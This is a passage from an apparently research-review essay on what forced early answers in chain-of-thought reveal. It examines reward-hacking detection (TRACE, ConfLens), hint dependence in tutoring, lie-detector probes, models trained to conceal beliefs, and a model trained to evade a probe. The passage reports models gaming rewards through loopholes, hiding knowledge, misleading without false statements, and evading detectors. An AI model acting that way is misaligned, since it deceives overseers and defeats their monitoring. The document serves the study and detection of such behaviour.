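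An intervention can also change the answer by altering something other than its target. When Merin replaced the directions for an intermediate value in problems that the model answered directly, the answer changed in 28–35% of pairs. After Merin removed the overlap with a digit copied from the question, the rate fell to 1–3%, so most of the original effect may have come from altering a premise. The correction also removed about half or more of the value's own signal, so the lower rate is hard to interpret. A direction for 49 could overlap with the direction for 147 in the same way.

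### Disturbing the model after it has answered

In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) switch off some of a model's units to decide whether it can stop once it has stated an answer. They first identify 256 units in the late layers of Qwen3-8B that make it more likely to keep writing after an answer but don't help it complete one. When the model states an answer, they briefly switch these units off and measure the stop margin, which is the score of the end-of-thinking marker minus the highest score of any other token. They also switch off two random sets of units for comparison. Each test runs in a temporary branch, which they discard afterwards.

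With h_B for the original margin, h_T for the margin after the targeted change and h₁ and h₂ for the margins after the random ones, they calculate

c = h_T − max(h₁, h₂) and d = max( |h₁ − h_B|, |h₂ − h_B| ).

A large c means switching off these particular units moves the model much closer to stopping, and a small d means random changes have little effect. Suppose the original margin is −4, the random changes give −3.8 and −4.1, and the targeted one gives 3. Then c is 6.8 and d is 0.2. The rule for mathematics problems requires c to be at least 6 and d to be at most 0.75, so it would accept the answer and stop.

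On 512 solutions to mathematics problems, this test stopped the model 86 times, always on a correct answer. The full method saved 2.6% of the reasoning computation. On multiple-choice questions with a smaller model, 71 of 190 stops were on wrong answers, though the model would have kept most of those answers anyway. On these questions, c separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.502). Qi and Jiang therefore describe c as a measure of whether a decision is stable.

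Stopping rules require something close to that stability. But measuring it can't reveal an answer the model hasn't written, because the test begins only after the answer is in the text, where the model can copy it.

### Whether a model retrieves its confidence

The attention-blocking experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest to testing retrieval against fresh inference. They tested whether a model works out its confidence when asked or retrieves a value it stored earlier. In their main experiments, Gemma 3 27B was given a trivia question, its own short answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence, ending with a colon. The state at the line break can't depend on the request, which comes later.

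Steering changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. Kumaran and colleagues also replaced the state at the line break in a confident trial with one from an unconfident trial. The rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Replacing the state at the next token did not lower the rating.

They then blocked attention in a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

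| What they blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| The colon from reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| The colon from reading the token after the line break (the control) | about 10% |
| The colon from reading the line break | up to about 21% |
| The line break from reading the answer | up to about 20% |

The last block took effect in earlier layers than the one before it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model gathers its confidence at the line break and retrieves it at the colon, rather than working out the rating from scratch.

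The steering and replacement experiments give good support to the first part of this conclusion, but the case against fresh inference is weaker. About four in five ratings survived even the most effective block, so the model must often have had another route. In a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no more effect than the control. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to more than a hundred tokens of instructions that could carry the confidence to the colon. But the model could also use the question and answer when processing those tokens, so blocking only the colon doesn't rule out that it worked out its confidence there.

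Reasoning models are probably harder to test this way. In Magistral Small, replacing the line-break state with an average had little visible effect, apparently because the confidence information was also present in several other places in the reasoning text. A confidence rating also concerns an answer the model has finished writing, whereas a forced answer interrupts the model when it may have no answer to evaluate.

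### A blocking test for forced answers

A cue can normally attend to the whole prefix, so a researcher could test where a forced answer comes from by blocking some of that access. Suppose a model has written "The sum is 147." and a lens decodes 49 at the full stop. The researcher keeps the stored keys and values, so the prefix states don't change, and adds the same cue with different parts of the prefix blocked. In one run, the cue can attend to the full stop but not to the question or the written numbers. In another, it can attend to the question and the numbers but not to the full stop or anything after it.

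| What the cue can read | Stored estimate at the full stop | Fresh inference | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prefix | 49 | 49 | a default, such as 0 |
| Only the full stop | 49 | loses 49 | probably the same default |
| Only the question and numbers | loses 49, unless the model can also divide at the cue | 49 | probably the same default |

If the model still answered 49 under both restrictions, it would have two ways to reach that answer. Patching could show which one it normally uses. The researcher would leave the whole prefix readable and replace only the state at the full stop with one from a problem whose answer is 52. If the reply changed to 52, the model was relying on the state at the full stop.

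The main difficulty is that the full stop may also hold copies of 147 and 3, which the model could use to do the division at the cue. Merin found that the last token of the prompt carried traces of every token the experiments varied. A researcher could address this by letting the cue attend to the full stop only in layers too late for the division. In Merin's direct-answer problems, the model seems to have finished reading the digits by layer 23 of 28. If the cue could attend to the full stop only from layer 24 onwards, the full stop would probably need to hold the finished answer already for the model to give it. As a positive control, the researcher could write 49 into the text and check that the model can still copy it under the same restriction.

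The opposite problem is that the token for 147 might already hold the quotient. To prevent this, the researcher could recompute the number tokens without letting them attend to one another, much as Mamidanna and colleagues did when they found that the model does arithmetic at the last token.

The restrictions must also apply to every token of the cue and the reply. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocks a model's final token from attending to the question about an image, and explains that the question's content still reaches it through the tokens in between, which have attended to the question.

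Written reasoning gives information more routes to the answer. Dalton blocked the final version of Olmo from reading the sentence that applied a carry, which disrupted the answer little more than blocking a random sentence. Also blocking the sentence that produced the carry reduced accuracy from 93% to 54%, while blocking a random pair of sentences reduced it to 79%. Blocking the same number of irrelevant tokens would show how much damage comes from the restriction itself. The prefix should also not state a candidate answer, because the models in *The Last Word Often Wins* often copied one.

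No published study appears to have run both halves of this test on forced answers taken partway through a chain of thought. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses one part of it to make models rely more on their written reasoning. The method fine-tunes a model, then blocks its answer tokens from attending to the question while leaving the reasoning tokens' states intact. Deleting the question and recomputing those states from the reasoning text alone gave lower accuracy. The states may therefore hold useful information from the question that isn't in the written reasoning, although deleting the question also gives the model less familiar input. Neither version hides the premises stated in the reasoning, so the model could still work out its answer from them.

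Merin's replacements at the five positions between the intermediate equation and the answer come closer, because they changed anything the model might have carried forward while leaving the original digits readable. They switched the model to the partner's answer in 8% of pairs. A later breakdown traced most of these switches to the equals sign immediately before the answer, where the model was about to write it. Replacing the state at the other four positions together gave the partner's answer in only 1–2% of pairs. So in these problems, the model carried forward little that affected its answer before it had to give one, but the problems used single digits and no written reasoning.

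## Inferring concealed knowledge and shortcuts

Some researchers use forced answers to support the stronger claim that a model knows or is doing something its written reasoning leaves out. The main application is detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. If the model describes the loophole in its chain of thought, a second model can read the text and flag the hack. Forced answers are meant for cases where the model appears from the text to be doing the task legitimately.

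### Answers that come too early

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, 2025) assume that a loophole is usually easier than the task, so a model that uses one should be able to give a rewarded answer early. To test this, they built loopholes into the training of several small models. In one loophole, each mathematics problem began with the correct answer, disguised as an ID number. In another, the grading program accepted any negative number. They made similar loopholes for coding problems.

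One problem asked for the most carrots a horse could earn by hopping around a chessboard, and its supposed ID was 0. The trained model calculated a net gain of 2 carrots, wrote that it should check this, and then concluded that the answer was 0. A reader might think the model was clumsily correcting itself.

Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning at set percentages of its length and adds an end-of-thinking marker and an opening answer tag. In mathematics, it samples five answers at each cut. TRACE records the share of answers that earn the reward, including those that earn it through the loophole, and its score is the area under the curve of these shares. For example, if the cuts come at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning and the shares are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, the score is 0.275. Shares of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1 at the same cuts give a score of 0.975. Wang and colleagues flag a response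 if its score is above the model's average score before training.

To determine which responses were hacks, the researchers either replaced the hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed, or regraded the same answer with the loophole removed. They compared TRACE with language models that read the full reasoning, using F1, which combines the share of hacks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. TRACE's F1 was more than 65% higher than that of a 72-billion-parameter monitor in mathematics, and more than 30% higher than that of a 32-billion-parameter monitor in code. When one model was given problems with and without the hint, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In code, TRACE reached 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1.

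An F1 of 0.6 is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flags every response scores 0.67 if half of them are hacks. A monitor that rarely flags anything scores close to zero, so the comparison in code may partly reflect how readily each detector flags responses.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, also measured an F1 of about 0.6 for TRACE on code and on multiple-choice logic questions. Early in mathematics training, before hacking became dominant, its F1 was at most 0.53. They were promoting a competing method, which scored about 0.8 on code and logic, but the TRACE paper's lead author was one of them.

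### Why early availability is enough

A model can score high on TRACE without having chosen an answer before the cue. The disguised ID stays in the prompt, so the model can read it when processing the cue, wherever the reasoning is cut off. A model that has learned to copy the ID whenever it has to answer would score high even if nothing in its state before the cue marked that number as the answer.

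The loophole for negative numbers makes this clearer, because the model doesn't need to have a particular answer. It only has to keep adding a minus sign, so it could reply −3 at one cut and −17 at the next and earn the reward both times.

TRACE does detect something the model has learned. Wang and colleagues gave the same prompts to a model trained without loopholes, and it usually earned the reward only once its reasoning had reached the answer. The number in the prompt was therefore not enough to produce early answers, and the difference came from training.

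But an early answer can have innocent causes. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may write long reasoning for problems that are easy for it, and that it can guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. They also expect that a model penalized for high TRACE scores during training would learn to hack only after writing its full reasoning, though they didn't test this.

### Detection without an answer key

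TRACE needs a program that can mark the early answers. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, instead compare them with the model's own final answer. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 50 grade-school mathematics problems twice, once normally and once with "Hint: the answer is" followed by the correct number. Every 30 tokens, they sampled five forced answers and calculated

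c(t) = the share of the five that match the final answer.

The main measure is the fraction of the reasoning completed when at least four of the five match for the first time. The median was 0.73 without the hint and 0.03 with it.

This measure ranked an unhinted trace as later than a hinted one 88% of the time (AUROC 0.878). With the best cutoff, it misclassified 11 of the 100 traces. Using the average of 1 − c(t) over the whole trace instead reduced the errors to nine. Shen and colleagues chose each cutoff on the same traces they scored, so we should expect more errors on new ones. They had originally expected honest reasoning to show more reversals in c(t), but counting reversals distinguished the two kinds of trace barely better than chance (AUROC 0.520).

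The detector identifies whether the prompt contained a hint, not whether the model depended on it. The model solved 40 of the 50 problems without the hint, so in most cases it could have used the hint, worked out the answer itself, or both. Shen and colleagues keep the hint in the prompt when they force answers, and they say the measure doesn't reveal hidden computation.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors can recognize when a response depends on a shortcut in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They count a response as a shortcut only if it fails once they remove the hint or correct the marking program. Their own detector, ConfLens, works without any known answer. It adds an answer cue after each step and measures the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. The table gives AUROCs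 for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Shortcut | Mathematics, TRACE / ConfLens | Code, TRACE / ConfLens |
|---|---|---|
| Hint presented as a professor's opinion | 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
| Unlabelled answer in the prompt, which training taught the model to use | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Faulty marking program | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.77 |

Both detectors are weakest when the hint is stated openly. One likely reason is that the model can read such a hint wherever its reasoning is cut off, even on problems it would have solved without the hint, so early answers do little to show whether the model relied on the hint or merely had access to it. Low entropy is also a doubtful sign that a model has committed to an answer, since it can be very confident in a placeholder.

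### Hiding the shortcut from the cue

*Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much early answers depend on the shortcut still being visible. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B to explain 1,000 mathematics problems as a tutor would, with the correct answer in a private note. They then forced the model to answer after different fractions of its explanation, first with the note in the prompt and then without it.

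| Share of the explanation kept | Correct with the note visible | Correct with the note removed | Correct when the explanation was written without a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 12.6% | 11.3% |

The early signal almost disappeared. The median TRACE score fell from 0.900, the highest possible with the cuts used, to 0.375, the same as for explanations written without a note. The model could have scored 0.900 by rereading the note at every cue, so that score doesn't by itself show that the model knew the answer and was only pretending to work it out.

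Removing the note also changes the model's internal state, because the model has to reprocess the explanation without it. If the model had stored the answer at the explanation's tokens, reprocessing would erase it. The experiment therefore shows that the first part of the explanation didn't reveal the answer, but not whether the original state contained it. Keeping the original state and blocking only the cue's attention to the note would test whether it did.

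In another condition, the note gave a number that was too high by one. Answers forced after a tenth of the explanation were right only 5% of the time, but 61% of the complete explanations ended with the right answer. The model presumably tended to repeat the note's number when forced to answer early, but it often reached a different conclusion when allowed to work through the problem. The early answer was therefore a poor guide to what the model would conclude, much as it was when Zhou and colleagues planted errors in the reasoning.

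The wrong notes did influence some answers. Of the 387 explanations that ended with a wrong answer, 272 ended with exactly the number in the note. This is better evidence that the model relied on the note than any early answer is, because it shows what happened when the note changed. It doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone, especially since the prompt told it to write as if it were deriving the answer.

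### Early answers in ordinary reasoning

Without a planted shortcut, answers that settle early may be a sign of sound reasoning. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared several automatic measures with human judgements of whether a model's reasoning supported its answer. One measured how much the answer distribution changed from one prefix to the next. Answers were less steady in the unfaithful traces, the opposite of what we would expect if early commitment were a sign of unfaithful reasoning (AUROC 0.374 in the expected direction).

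A measure based on removing single steps also did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.349. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has genuinely solved a problem can derive the answer again when a step is missing. If so, honest reasoning looks unimportant on this measure because the model makes up for the missing step with new inference.

Among wrong answers, which contained 69% of the unfaithful reasoning, none of these measures did detectably better than chance. The human judges saw only the text, so their labels may miss shortcuts that left no trace in it. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that a detector built for planted hints will work on ordinary reasoning.

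### A forecast made before the reasoning

The forecasting study *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* claims more broadly that reasoning mostly sharpens a choice the model has already made. It tested a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict news events, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing. Most prompts included several news articles. For each question, the researchers collected ten answers with reasoning and ten after an empty thinking block.

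Forced and reasoned answers matched on 67% of the 302 test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from other sources. The model's stated confidence was also similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the model gave the correct answer after reasoning 4% of the time and the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In the remaining 24%, it presumably gave a different wrong answer.

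These results are good evidence that the written reasoning added little accuracy on these questions. A match of 67% may also be close to the most we could expect. In a smaller model from the same family, reasoned answers matched the most common reasoned answer at most 66% of the time, even at a low temperature.

But forecasting from articles mostly involves finding a plausible candidate and weighing the evidence for it, and a model may be able to do that in one pass after the cue. The smaller model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and about 30% of the time when they didn't. For questions like these, a model would have little need to store its choice before the cue.

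The word "choice" is also too strong for many of the questions. The researchers took the eight most probable forced answers, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The entropy H is 0 if one answer has all the probability and ln 8, or about 2.08, if all eight are equally likely. It ranged from 0 to 2.1, so on some questions the model was almost evenly divided among eight candidates. After reasoning, the model was right on about 56% of the third of questions with the lowest entropy, compared with 13% of the third with the highest. It is reasonable to say that the model chose early on the low-entropy questions, but on the high-entropy ones it seems to have had only a list of possibilities.

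Reasoning raised the probability of the leading candidate on two thirds of the questions, which the study calls sharpening. Copying could produce some of this increase. The second measurement comes after the model has written its reasoning, which often names an answer, so a model that only copied the last candidate in the text would also show sharpening.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on features of the forced-answer distribution, including its entropy, to decide which questions the model should answer immediately. Answering those questions immediately saved 30–47% of tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

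The researchers also looked for articles that affected a forecast without appearing in the reasoning. They removed one article at a time from the smaller model's prompts and found 460 cases where the model's stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of them (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it would by chance. The study's "lie detector", a probe trained to predict whether the forecast would prove correct, moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

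The evidence doesn't fully support that name. Each stated probability was an average of three samples, so a shift of 0.05 could sometimes be due to chance, in which case there was no influence to disclose. A model could also be affected by an article and not mention it, even if it holds no contrary belief. When the researchers added a fabricated article, the model adopted and openly cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted it without citing it on only 2.5%.

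### Looking for knowledge without asking for it

If a model's answers might not reflect the information it has, researchers can look for that information in its activations instead. They call this eliciting latent knowledge. It is difficult because training a probe normally requires labels, and people can't label questions when the model has information they lack.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using logical consistency in place of labels. Their method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and records the model's activations for both. It removes the average difference between the two sets, so the probe can't simply detect the words "yes" and "no". The probe then assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two statements, and training minimizes

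(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one is close to zero, so it penalizes a probe that gives both statements 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This method doesn't ask the model for an answer, but it still involves new computation. The model processes each candidate answer before the probe reads the activations, so it may evaluate the statement for the first time at that point. Burns and colleagues say the method works only if the model "actively evaluates the truth" of its input, and that it is unclear when this happens. They also didn't test the method on models that were lying.

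Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that this method and Azaria and Mitchell's, which does use labels, failed in basic ways. According to the accompanying post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they ran the tests on LLaMA 30B. The probes trained with labels were more than 80% accurate on common facts, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even for probes trained on some other negations.

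Their deeper objection is that properties other than truth also satisfy the consistency condition. A statement and its negation would also get opposite labels if the probe detected what most Westerners believe, or what is true according to some story. The training objective doesn't favor truth over these alternatives, and adding more consistent sentences wouldn't necessarily help.

### Models trained to hide what they know

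To test whether a detector can find concealed knowledge, researchers need a model that verifiably has some. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to say the opposite of what they believed and used their chains of thought to verify the hidden beliefs. The accompanying post of the same name says that most earlier models trained for this purpose don't verifiably have concealed knowledge.

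Cooney compared a judge that read the chain of thought, a classifier based on output probabilities, and two kinds of activation probe. On 31 models whose prompts led them to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every detector except the judge did much worse. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.82. This score is partly an artefact, because Cooney selected beliefs that were readable in the chain of thought. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

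*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internal state to detect knowledge that the model won't reveal, but it also reports a model trained to evade this detection. A negative result from a probe is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't concealing knowledge, particularly if developers have used that probe in training. The paper recommends using its method alongside other checks in an audit.

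Probes can also fail when a model is role-playing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes it tested failed, especially at telling a character's right answers from the same character's wrong ones. A forced answer would be ambiguous in the same way, because it could reflect what the character would say rather than what the model believes.

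Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

Internal readings do not always contain more information than the model's words. In the forecasting study, a probe on the smaller model separated right from wrong forecasts no better than the model's stated confidence did (both AUROCs were about 0.76), but it was better calibrated. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time, while the probe's probabilities were much closer to the actual rates. On two other models, the probes also separated right from wrong forecasts better than stated confidence did, but for one of these the advantage was no longer clear without the traces that had leaked the answer.

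Activation readings can also catch shortcuts without revealing a belief. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which detects reward hacking in code, caught 84% of hacks as the model wrote them, at the looser of its two thresholds. It learns from examples of hacking, so it only has to recognize the activation patterns that accompany it.

### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we treat it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind a representation read by a probe, but we can apply the same conditions to a forced answer by treating the cue as the method of reading.

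Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Forced answers often meet this requirement, for example on questions that mainly test recall. The requirement is harder to apply partway through a hard problem, because we usually don't know whether the model should already have a view. A wrong forced answer at that point could mean a false belief or no belief at all.

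To be coherent, a model must give the same answer when a researcher rewords a question, and compatible answers to logically related questions. Mo and colleagues' comparison of two cues showed that forced answers often fail the first requirement early in the reasoning and meet it more often later. To test the second requirement, a researcher could interrupt the model after it writes 147 and ask in one branch for the final answer and in another whether that answer is even. Replies of 49 and "yes" would be evidence that the model had not settled on an answer, but replies of 49 and "no" would be only weak evidence that it had, because the model could do the division after the interruption in both branches.

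Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement is that a model should represent truth consistently across subjects, so that the same method of reading works for all of them. Researchers can add a cue such as "The final answer is" to almost any problem, but this doesn't show that the model meets the requirement, because the cue leaves the model to find the information wherever it is and convert it into an answer. The readings also don't mean the same thing in every subject, since confidence in a forced answer was a much better stopping signal on mathematics problems than on questions of fact.

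Use is the hardest condition for a forced answer to meet. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If changing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the model was using that representation. The equivalent test for a forced answer would be to change the supposed estimate before the cue and see whether the model's natural continuation changes along with its forced answer.

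Existing results suggest that a model can give a forced answer that it does not rely on when it continues. The wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues planted usually reappeared in the forced answers but hardly affected the final ones.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. If they must, a new calculation could still reasonably change the answer, but a brief flip after an uninformative sentence would count against a belief.

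### Belief as a disposition

A critic could reply that these standards are too strict. We attribute beliefs to other people without knowing how their brains store them, because this helps us predict what they will say and do. On this deflationary view, a model believes the answer is 49 if it gives 49 under various cues, keeps that answer when it continues reasoning, and uses it when its actions depend on the answer. It doesn't matter whether the model stored the number or works it out each time.

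Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation. In decision theory, for instance, researchers can reconstruct a person's beliefs from their preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models for practical reasons, because researchers have excellent access to the internal states and, in the two authors' view in 2024, little behaviour from which to infer beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Philosophy of AI* that training a model to predict the next word doesn't rule out its representing the world.

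The deflationary view is reasonable for many purposes. Someone deciding whether to stop a model's reasoning needs to know that its answer will last, and a stable disposition is enough for that. The view also greatly weakens Audi's distinction between having a belief and being disposed to form one. But it doesn't make every forced answer a belief. In Mo and colleagues' fraction problem, the model answered "D" at one cutoff point after another, but this stable disposition was of no use for anything else.

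The view that a model believes whatever it can quickly work out is less helpful for showing that a model is concealing something. On this view, almost any chain of thought leaves out many of the model's beliefs, and leaving one out isn't concealment. Accusing a model of hiding an answer implies that the answer was already affecting what it wrote. A forced answer can't establish this by itself, since the model may have found the answer only after the cue. A more direct test is to change the suspected source and let the model write its reasoning again, as Shen, Shang and colleagues did with the wrong notes.
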